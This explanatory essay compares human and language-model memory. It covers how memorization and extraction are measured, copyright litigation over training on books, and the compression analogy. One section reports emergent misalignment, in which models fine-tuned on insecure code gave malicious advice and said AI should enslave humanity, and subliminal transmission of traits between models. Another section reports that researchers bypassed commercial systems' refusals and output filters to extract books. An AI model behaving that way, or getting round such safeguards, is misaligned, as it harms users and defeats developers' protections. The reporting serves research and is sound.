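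*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that language models can generate long passages that match their training data exactly, and researchers have extracted long stretches of some books. This is well beyond an ordinary reader, but it does not mean that a model can recite everything it was trained on. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, cites an estimate that GPT-J, an early open model, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. The estimate depends on how the researchers defined memorization, and it is compatible with the model being unable to reproduce most of its training text. A lawyer's claim that a model, like a reader, cannot recite a book may therefore be true of only some books.

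In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20 without error. This gap has little to do with training, because the digits were still in each model's input when it answered, whereas people saw them one at a time and could not look back. Telling the models to imitate a person with a limited memory made little difference on most tasks. Allowing them to keep only four short notes brought their scores closer to human ones, but they did not always forget the same kinds of things as people.

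### Forgetting

People can recall roughly 10 to 25% of a day's details after one night, a range that *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) takes from two earlier studies. They forget quickly at first and then more slowly, and they lose exact details before the gist. Stories follow the same pattern. In *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023), the clauses people recalled most often formed a summary of the plot.

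A model does not forget with time as a person does. A copy of its weights left on a disk for ten years will give the same probabilities as on the day it was saved, so a private address will not fade from the model the way it would from a former neighbor's memory.

A model does lose information when a developer trains it on something new. If a developer trains a model on French and then only on chemistry, each later update reduces the loss on chemistry, and nothing in the calculation preserves the model's French, although many of the same weights serve both. The model may become much worse at French, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers reduce it by, for example, limiting how large the weights can grow or how many artificial neurons are active at once. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* points out that a brain that used something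 very close to backpropagation would have the same problem. Researchers don't yet know how brains avoid it.

New experiences can interfere with old memories in people too, but someone who takes up chemistry does not usually forget how to speak French. A model's forgetting also does not have to follow the human order, in which details are lost first and the gist last, because the damage depends on which weights the new training changes.

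### Learning after training

A person who learns on Monday that a colleague has changed her surname will probably still know the new name on Tuesday. A model with fixed weights can use the new name as long as it remains in the input, but won't have it in the next conversation unless the system supplies it again.

Using information from the input in this way is called in-context learning. Models gain this ability through large-scale training, though it can look very much like a person picking something up quickly. Charpentier and colleagues found that the BabyLM entrants' models could not do it reliably. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism for it develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, more than 20 times the number of words a 12-year-old has heard.

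Developers have several ways of making the effects last longer. *Learning to Remember*, a survey from October 2026, distinguishes memory stored outside the weights, memory in the weights, and memory that lets an AI agent improve by reusing its own experience. Engineers call some of these "episodic" or "semantic" memory, after types of human memory. The survey recommends the terms as aids to design but warns against taking them as evidence that the systems remember as people do. A chatbot that greets a user by name after a month may just have received a stored note with the name in it. An operator can delete such a note much more easily than a fact in the weights.

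Some of these systems forget in a human way because programmers designed them to. *Can an LLM dream?* describes an agent whose text memory is limited to 19,500 tokens after its first night and 117,000 after its tenth. The researchers set these limits by hand to imitate the human forgetting curve, and their code deletes details first.

The closest equivalent to lifelong human learning would be a model whose weights keep changing as people use it. Researchers call this continual or online learning. It was still mostly a research goal in 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4* mentions it as a future approach that the model's ability to handle long inputs might help researchers explore.

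### Where people and models are alike

Both people and models find patterns in many examples and apply them to new cases. The BabyLM Challenge tests this with invented verbs such as "veed", and compares the past tenses a model prefers with those people prefer. The models' scores stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. Charpentier and colleagues suggest this might mark a shift from memorization or overgeneralization to true generalization.

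People and models also make some of the same mistakes. After studying a list such as "bed, rest, tired", people often think they saw "sleep". *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models also tend to accept related words that weren't on the list, even though they recall the list itself nearly perfectly.

Repetition helps both people and neural networks remember, but a network's better recall of frequent text may not come from repetition alone. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained models on artificial languages with known grammars. In one experiment, they tracked three strings that appeared with different frequencies. The model reached a fixed standard of recall on the most frequent string after 6 passes through the data, and on the others after 10 and 12. However,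 the frequent strings shared more rules with the rest of the data, so a model could predict them fairly well without training on them. When the researchers counted only recall beyond this level, the order reversed and the model began to memorize the rarest string first.

Ghosh and colleagues compare this to an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. Both can recite it, but the German speaker needs less rote memory because they can work out much of the text from knowing the language. The researchers also found that models memorized some strings before they reached their best performance on new ones. Memorizing and learning therefore overlapped in these models, whereas teachers often contrast a pupil who understands a lesson with one who has merely memorized it.

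The similarity scientists cite most often is in prediction. A word's surprisal is the model's loss on that word, so it is higher for less probable words. In the earlier example, "mat" has a surprisal of 1 bit after "The cat sat on the", and "sofa" has 3.3 bits. People tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly. Bazin and colleagues cite strong evidence that surprisal helps predict reading times, eye movements and brain activity, and that the brain may itself be predicting the next word.

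These correlations show that a model's probabilities capture something that affects human readers, but not that the model arrives at them as a brain does. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* notes that models with incompatible assumptions can produce the same memory phenomena, and the same is true of reading. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which limiting a model's memory made it better at predicting where human readers struggle, which suggests that the unrestricted model was doing something readers cannot. In the BabyLM Challenge, further training steadily improved grammar scores but was not strongly related to how well models predicted reading times.

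The correlations are also weak evidence about learning, because they compare an adult reader with a finished model, and the two could have acquired their expectations in entirely different ways. Training the model on only as many words as a child hears does not fully solve this problem. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that what children hear and how adults read are separate matters, and that with so little text the results depend mainly on the model's design.

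### Whether a model draws the lessons a person would

Some people who are hopeful about AI safety compare training a model to raising a child. They expect a model given good examples to draw the lessons a sensible person would. Whether it does depends on how it generalizes beyond those examples, which two experiments from 2025 tested.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, which means they trained them further on a small, specialized dataset. In the examples, a user asked for help with code and received code with security holes, with no warning. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. The models sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humanity. This effect, which was stronger in some models than in others, became known as emergent misalignment.

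A human programmer whose employer told them to write bad code might become careless or cynical, but few people would expect them to start recommending the enslavement of humanity, so the comparison with a person predicts the model's broad misalignment poorly. It better predicts how the purpose of the code affects the result. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. People also judge an act by its apparent purpose, and they would not accuse a teacher who demonstrates how burglars pick locks of teaching burglary.

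Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They found that the damage was broad but uneven across questions. Using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, they could partly predict which answers would get worse, which suggests that the outcome depends on the original model as well as on the bad examples. Fine-tuning also shifted internal activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions, which would explain how training on code could affect answers about something else. Varying the training schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

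In the second experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues used training data with no visible connection to the trait being taught. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as an obsession with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes acquired the trait and could answer a question about its favorite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found this subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another team found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

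A student model can acquire its teacher model's fondness for cats by training on lists of numbers the teacher generated, which would not happen to a person who studied a cat lover's lists. The words "teacher" and "student" are especially misleading here because a human student learns from what a lesson means, and these numbers had no meaning related to cats. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. If the numbers had carried a hidden message in the ordinary sense, training a different model on them should have worked too. The result suggests instead that the effect depends on a similarity between the two models' weights, which lets training on one model's output move the other closer to it.

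The 2026 follow-up attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If this is right, subliminal learning may be less of a danger when developers train all the weights. The follow-up focused on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which also makes the explanation harder to check for the models in which the effect was first reported.

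Both experiments weaken the assumption that developers can read the training examples and know what a model will learn from them. A reviewer could have recognized the insecure code as bad without foreseeing its effect on unrelated conversations. A reviewer would have found nothing objectionable in the numbers, and a filter that removed every mention of cats would have left that dataset unchanged.

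## How researchers measure what a model has memorized

A developer may know that a novel was in the training data without knowing whether the weights hold its exact wording. Researchers therefore study memorization through the model's predictions, usually by extraction, which means prompting the model to reproduce text from its training data.

Extraction differs from regurgitation, in which a model reproduces training data during ordinary use without anyone trying to make it do so. A passage can be easy to extract but almost never appear in ordinary use, so a measurement of one is a poor guide to the other.

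### The probability of a passage

The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, or about 75 words. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. Early versions used greedy decoding, which produces a single output and therefore a single success or failure. This misses passages that the model would often reproduce under sampling. More recent studies calculate the probability of the exact continuation instead:

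P(continuation | opening) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigns to the first correct token after the opening, p₂ is the probability it assigns to the second once the first is in place, and so on to the end. Researchers can find these probabilities without generating any text. They feed in all 100 tokens, and one pass through the model gives the probability of each.

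Because the formula multiplies fifty numbers, small differences per token become enormous differences for the passage. If every token has the same probability, the results are:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Average number of tries to get it once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 194 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 0.125 | 2⁻¹⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | about 10⁴⁵ |

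If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95, it will reproduce a 50-token passage about once in 13 tries. If the probability were 0.125 per token, a computer making a billion tries every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have produced the passage. Luck is therefore not a serious explanation when a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage once in 13 tries.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001. They chose this threshold to be cautious and checked it against text that the models could not have memorized.

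### Ruling out predictable text and leading prompts

A continuation can have a high probability for reasons other than memorization. Any good model of English will complete "the United States of", and a prompt can also contain the answer. Cooper (2026) notes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that if a prompt includes the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and tells a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot will do so whether or not it has memorized the book.

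To check whether a test measures memorization, researchers can run it on similar text that was not in the training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) call this a matched comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They told an open model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it. The model repeated both sets at the same rate, so the test provided no evidence of memorization.

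The same check exposed a less obvious weakness in an earlier method, which searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a chosen sentence. The method found a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but the researchers also used it to make Llama 2 13B produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Finding such a prompt therefore cannot prove that a model memorized the sentence, though Llama 2 13B may well have memorized Gretzky's line.

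A matched comparison also shows how long a correct continuation must be to be good evidence of memorization. The researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training. With greedy decoding, the model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for 10 tokens, but the false-positive rate estimated from the comparison passages was 1.84%. Testing only the training data would therefore have overstated memorization. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single matching passage that turned out to be in the training data.

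For tests that give a probability rather than a yes or no, the researchers turn the comparison into a formal rule. They score a suspect passage and a set of comparison passages in the same way, then calculate:

p-value = (1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) ÷ (number of comparison passages + 1)

If a passage outscores all 999 comparison passages, its p-value is 1 in 1,000, meaning that a passage the model was never trained on would rank first in at most 1 in 1,000 such tests. This holds only if the comparison passages are comparable to the tested passage and were absent from the training data. A passage that fails the test may still be in the weights, since another prompt might have revealed it.

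The 2025 book study used two controls of this kind. In the first, Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only four small areas of the book counted as extracted. These were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, that were probably in Phi 4's training data from other sources. In the second, they tested Meta's Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached the threshold. In one of the books, a novel, the remaining passages all had probabilities below one in a quadrillion.

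Some published results lack such controls. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper that some plaintiffs wanted to cite in court, reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper argues that its method was invalid. The researchers gave each model detailed plot summaries, which often contained phrases from the book, and generated 100 outputs for every excerpt. For a book of 300 excerpts, that makes 30,000 outputs, or roughly 100 times as much text as the book. They counted any run of five matching words, such as "two cups on the table", after removing some of the overlap with the prompt. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine matches hundreds of words long. Without a control on books the models had never encountered, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% was memorization.

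### Two books, one model

To measure how much of a book a model had memorized, Cooper and colleagues tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character. For *The Great Gatsby*, they ran about 27,000 overlapping tests. They then calculated what share of the book's text fell within at least one successful continuation. They did this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training.

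The results for two of these books are far apart. One is the first Harry Potter novel, and the other is *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta. Both were in the training data of all three models in this table, which gives the share of each book that the researchers could extract at two levels of probability:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
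|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Each of these tests supplied 50 tokens of the real text, so the figures do not show that anyone could extract the whole novel from the model in one piece. The researchers tried a harder test on Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few characters of the novel, and fed its own output back to it. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they inserted the next chapter number each time but supplied no more of the story. The result matched the 304-page book with a score of 99.2%. Most of the differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum".

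Lemley and Cooper report that the same code and the first sentence of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* produced hundreds of pages of that book almost word for word. Given the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*, the model produced a plausible monologue that soon departed from the novel's text but named its hero, James Stark, whose name was not in the prompt. The model had retained something about the novel, perhaps from the book or from reviews, but not its wording.

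According to the book study, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. An average would hide this contrast. A developer who calls memorization rare and an author who calls a model a copying machine could both cite Llama 3.1 70B as evidence. For most of the 200 books, the test detected little or no memorization in most of the models.

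Much of this evidence comes from one overlapping group of researchers. Cooper worked on the 2025 book study and the later tests of near-verbatim copies and commercial systems. Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in copyright cases. The group's extraction of *Harry Potter* helps authors, while the variation between books helps AI companies by making it harder for authors to sue as a single class.

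### Repetition, size and the length of the prompt

Early studies, most of them from 2021 to 2023, found that models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in the training data, and that larger models memorize more. They also found that researchers can extract more memorized text by prompting a model with a longer opening passage. These findings still hold on average, but they poorly predict how much of any particular book a model has memorized.

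Repetition probably helps explain why models reproduce so much of popular books in these tests, since readers quote the books and copies and excerpts circulate online. The seven largest models in the 2025 study had all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous lines that many websites repeat. Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates before training.

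Model size alone predicts much less about memorization. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with roughly 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Those two models are similar in size to the Llama model, but their developers have not said whether they trained on Books3. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions usually memorized more than older ones. In the table above, the small Pythia model had memorized slightly more of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% level than a Llama model nearly six times as large.

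Prompt length changes how much memorized text a test finds, even though the model's weights stay the same. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. However, they could not extract some sections of Coates's book at any prompt length they tried.

### Near-verbatim copies

A model that reproduced a whole page of *Harry Potter* but wrote "Mom" for "Mum" would fail an exact-match test, though few readers would call the page a new text. Researchers therefore also look for near-verbatim passages, which match the original except for small differences.

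Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. After one 50-token opening, Llama 1 13B had these three likely continuations, all within a few small edits of Fitzgerald's text:

| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Greedy output, slightly different from the book | 0.1477 |
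| Exact text of the book | 0.1431 |
| Another slightly different version | 0.0671 |
| **Total** | **0.3579** |

Greedy decoding always gives the first version, so the traditional test would record a failure. Based on the probability of the exact text, the model would reproduce it in about one try in seven. Counting all three versions raises the rate to more than one in three, and other close versions could raise it further.

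Adding up the probabilities of every close version is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token passage differ from it in at most two places. Random sampling is slow too, because a reliable estimate can take about 100,000 outputs for a single passage. The researchers used a form of beam search to find the most probable continuations, kept those close enough to the original and added their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the probability that the model produces a close version, and finding it takes about as much computing as generating 20 random outputs.

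This method let the researchers extract 2.57% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B, up from 1.42%. Some passages with no chance of exact reproduction had a probability above 0.85 of appearing in a slightly altered form. Earlier studies that looked only for exact matches therefore missed many passages.

### Memorized but out of reach

Better controls have also separated the claim that a model has memorized a passage from the claim that somebody could extract it, which earlier work often treated as the same. In the first-principles study, Cooper and colleagues paired books from the training data with newer books by the same authors. They removed quotations of older works from the newer books, such as lines of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the latest *Hunger Games* novel. The most probable remaining passage then set the threshold for the older book.

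For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which for 50 tokens means a typical probability of about 0.3 or 0.4 per token. By this standard, the model had memorized 31.3% of Coates's book, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. For a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold.

A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries to produce with 95% confidence. At a thousand tries a second, that would take almost seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it beats the matched comparison and someone could almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or 18.7% if near-verbatim copies count.

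The larger percentages depend heavily on which comparison book is used. Two novels by the same author may differ in predictability, and a single book cannot guarantee an error rate as the Wikipedia test does. But 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still exceeded the threshold after the researchers raised it 100,000-fold.

### Commercial systems

The experiments on open models leave out the filters and refusals that companies add to their products. To test whether these prevent extraction, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system a short piece of a book's opening and repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying any more of the text. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. Their best-known result is again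 for the first Harry Potter novel:

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Complied with the first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | No |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards to get Claude and GPT-4.1 to continue the text. They also adjusted each system's settings to avoid output filters. The table reports one run per system, with different settings for each, so it does not rank the systems by how much they had memorized or how safe they were. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect the refusal rather than the contents of its weights.

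*Harry Potter* was unusually easy to extract. The researchers had chosen most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, but most runs still recovered no more than 10% of a book. Claude's output covered more than 94% of four books, two of which are out of copyright. The procedure failed at the first step on all four systems for the romance novel *The Duchess War* and for a control novel published in July 2025, after the systems were trained.

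The rule about length also excluded text that a casual reader might mistake for the original. In one run, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar, a character in *A Game of Thrones*, fights pale creatures in the snow. The scene followed the novel's plot and used its names, but the researchers recovered none of the novel's wording and counted the run as zero.

Recovering *Harry Potter* cost about $120 with Claude and $2.44 with Gemini, not counting the effort of developing the method. Most readers would find it easier to buy the book, but the experiment shows that the safeguards of 2025 did not reliably stop models from reproducing memorized books.

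### Extraction and ordinary use

All these experiments measure what a model produces when someone supplies the opening of a known text to get the rest. How often a chatbot reproduces memorized text also depends on how often its users type such openings and on what the filters block. Lemley and Cooper note that researchers have seldom studied how often this happens. The largest published figures come from the parties to the OpenAI litigation.

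OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one per 830,000 conversations. The count appears in the company's brief of October 23, 2026, as summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), and in the earlier September filings described in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI adds that the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates. For the books in the authors' case, it puts the rate at no more than 0.00007% of conversations, or seven in ten million, and says the copied text was typically a few dozen words long, as reported in MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

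The publishers dispute the sample. According to The National Law Review, they first asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, about 0.5% of the conversations it had kept. In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in July, they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, alleging that the company had failed to preserve other logs. They also asked the court to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation.

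The date of a conversation also matters because OpenAI at some point added a filter to block regurgitated books and articles. A low rate of regurgitation with the filter in place would be evidence about the whole system rather than the model alone. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter was added.

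If OpenAI's count is right, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 instances of regurgitation. This low rate doesn't contradict the extraction results, because few people open a chat by typing the first line of a novel and asking for the rest. A model can have memorized a whole book even if no user ever prompts it to output the text. A court needs logs of real use to learn how often readers receive copied text, but those logs can't replace an extraction test for an author who wants to show that a model has memorized a book.

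### The comparison with brain scans

Some critics accept the measurements but dispute what they prove about the model. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, compare extraction with experiments that reconstruct pictures from brain activity. A person in a scanner looks at an image, and software uses the recorded signals to produce a similar one. The signals contain information about the picture, but few people would conclude that the brain holds a copy of it. The software, trained on many natural images, fills in what the signals leave out.

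On this view, extraction also depends on knowledge that the researcher brings. Cooper and colleagues extracted passages from *The Great Gatsby* by prompting the models with other passages from the book. Haviv and colleagues contrast this with a PDF reader, which can open any PDF without being given information about its contents. They also note that an expert can use prior knowledge and considerable effort to restore a deleted file from traces on a disk. They argue that reconstruction methods do not distinguish such a disk from one that still holds the file. They accept that a trained model encodes information about its training data, but deny that extraction shows that the model contains a copy. Whether it contains a copy is partly a legal question.

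Lemley and Cooper reply that the comparison is wrong about where the recovered content comes from. In the scanner experiments, a separate program produces the picture from an indirect signal. In extraction, the model under study generates the text itself. A prompt can determine whether memorized text comes out, but the text must already be encoded in the weights. A well-controlled test rules out the prompt as its source.

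The comparison therefore depends on where the recovered details come from, and for *Harry Potter* the evidence favors Lemley and Cooper. A prompt made up of a few characters and a series of chapter numbers cannot supply a 304-page novel. The same code with a longer prompt failed to reproduce *Sandman Slim*, so the method does not just fill in missing details the way the picture software does.

Haviv and colleagues have a stronger case where the probabilities are low. If the exact passage appears once in a thousand outputs, a researcher can recognize it only by comparing the outputs with the book. This is far more difficult for the parts of *The Da Vinci Code* that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear. Such passages may have left a measurable trace in the weights, but a person without the book could not use the model to read them.

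## In what sense a model is a compressed form of its training data

People who argue that a model contains the works in its training data often say that training compresses those works. The court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* heard in May 2025 that the plaintiffs' expert held this view, according to a transcript that Sag quotes in *The Fallacy of Compression*. The expert compared training to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of its contents, and concluded that training is not transformative because a model merely repeats its training data. Alex Reisner reached a similar conclusion in *AI's Memorization Crisis* (The Atlantic, 2026), an article about the extraction of books from commercial systems. He wrote that language models "don't 'learn'—they copy".

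The word "compression" covers three different claims:

- A program can use a model that predicts text well to compress text without losing anything.
- Training produces a set of weights that summarizes a much larger dataset.
- Someone can recover a particular work from the weights.

The claim about prediction is a mathematical result, and it holds even for a model that has memorized nothing. The claim about summaries is also true, but a summary may keep a text's wording, its facts or only the grammar of its language. In the experiments on *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, how much text could be recovered varied from one work to the next. Calling a model a copy of all its training data requires that all of the data be recoverable, which neither of the other claims implies.

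### Prediction and code length

A computer usually stores each English letter or space in 8 bits, so "mat and" takes 56 bits. A program with a language model can use far fewer by giving the shortest codes to the most probable continuations. The standard method for this is arithmetic coding.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model and the same opening, "The cat sat on the". The sender's program divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. With the later figures from the earlier example, "mat" gets the range from 0 to 0.5, "floor" gets 0.5 to 0.7, and so on. The next token is "mat", so the program keeps that token's range and divides it among the tokens that could come after "mat". If "and" has a probability of 0.25, it gets a quarter of the range, say from 0.25 to 0.375. In binary, every number in this range starts with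 0.010, so the sender transmits the three bits 010.

The receiver's program makes the same divisions with the same model. It finds that 010 falls in the range for "mat" and then in the range for "and", so it recovers both words exactly.

In this example "mat" costs 1 bit and "and" costs 2. A token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, and the code length of a whole text is the sum:

code length = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ

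A real encoder needs fewer than two bits beyond the theoretical code length for the entire text, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). The formula for that length is the same as the one for a language model's loss, added up over all the tokens. Reducing the loss in training therefore also shortens the code, even if the developer has no interest in compression. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026), which applies the method to sound, notes that researchers can calculate from a model's loss how well it would compress data, without running an encoder.

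Delétang and colleagues tested the method on the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. They compared two ordinary compression programs with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and with a tiny model that they had trained on the first tenth of the same text:

| Compressor | Compressed text | Compressed text plus the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 323 MB | 323 MB |
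| LZMA2, used in 7-Zip | 230 MB | 230 MB |
| Tiny model, 3.2 million weights | 170 MB | 177 MB |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 83 MB | about 140,000 MB |

In results from 2023, Chinchilla shortened the text to 8.3% of its original size, or between 2.5 and 3 bits per token if a token averages four characters. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the performance of such compressors depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts.

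### Why the weights are not an archive

The last column of the table matters most to the legal argument. A zip file contains everything needed to restore a document, apart from a small general-purpose program. To restore the Wikipedia text, however, a computer needs the 83 MB message to specify which text to produce and Chinchilla's weights to decode that message. With the tiny model, the message makes up 96% of the total, so most of the information about that particular text is outside the weights.

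If the decoder is given random coin tosses instead of a compressed message, it still produces text, and each token appears with the probability the model assigns it. This is equivalent to sampling, which is how chatbots usually generate text. An ordinary chatbot answer is in this sense a decompressed random message, and there is usually no original document to restore.

Memorized text is the exception because it needs only a very short message. At 3 bits per token, a 100,000-token novel needs a message of about 37,500 bytes. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 0.99, the message would shrink to less than 200 bytes, and the weights would supply nearly all the remaining information. The threshold in the book experiments, a probability of 0.001 for a 50-token passage, corresponds to a code length of about 10 bits, compared with roughly 150 bits for the same length of ordinary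 prose. A model can therefore work much like an archive for one book but contain far too little information to restore another.

Predictable data also has a short code, so a short message does not by itself prove memorization. Chinchilla, which was trained on text, compressed small grayscale images better than PNG and speech recordings better than FLAC, although those formats were designed for images and sound. The researchers thought the training data was unlikely to include encoded images or recordings, and attributed the result to in-context learning from the earlier part of each input. Wikipedia, by contrast, was in the training data, so memorization may partly explain the 8.3%.

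A compressor can also serve as a predictor. Delétang and colleagues used gzip to generate pictures, though noisy ones, by giving a higher probability to any continuation that gzip could compress into fewer bits. Nobody would infer from this that gzip, a program of a few kilobytes, contains a library of pictures, yet the same reasoning would lead to that conclusion if "language modeling is compression" were enough to show that a model holds copies.

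### The blurry JPEG

The best-known version of the compression analogy is in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). The essay begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. A floor plan showed three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but on the copy all three were labeled 14.13. To save space, the machine stored a single image for regions that looked alike, and it had used one image for all three labels. The copy was sharp, so nobody could detect the error without checking the original.

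Chiang compares ChatGPT to a lossy compressed copy of the web. He says it keeps the gist of the text but not the exact words, and fills the gaps with plausible sentences. He concludes that a model that has lost most of the original will often make things up, and that a user who looks for an exact quotation will "never get an exact match".

Gaps in what a model retains are a reasonable explanation for many invented answers, although the analogy does not show which answers are invented. The conclusion about quotations depends on the loss being uniform, as it roughly is in a JPEG, where the same procedure removes fine detail from the whole picture. Language models do not lose detail uniformly. Researchers published a study on extracting training data from them in 2021, two years before Chiang's essay, and have since recovered nearly all of one *Harry Potter* novel.

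Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) keep the JPEG analogy but correct it in *The Files are in the Computer*, writing that "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry", a line Lemley and Cooper quote. A model keeps some passages exactly, others almost exactly, and only general patterns from the rest. The correction matters in court because an author sues over a particular work, which the model may have kept closely or only as general patterns.

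Cooper and Grimmelmann also point out differences unrelated to blur. Each JPEG in a collection has its own bits, and any computer can open it by a standard procedure. The collection's owner can search it and list its contents. A developer has no comparable way to list the works a model has memorized, so the JPEG analogy makes models sound easier to inspect than they are.

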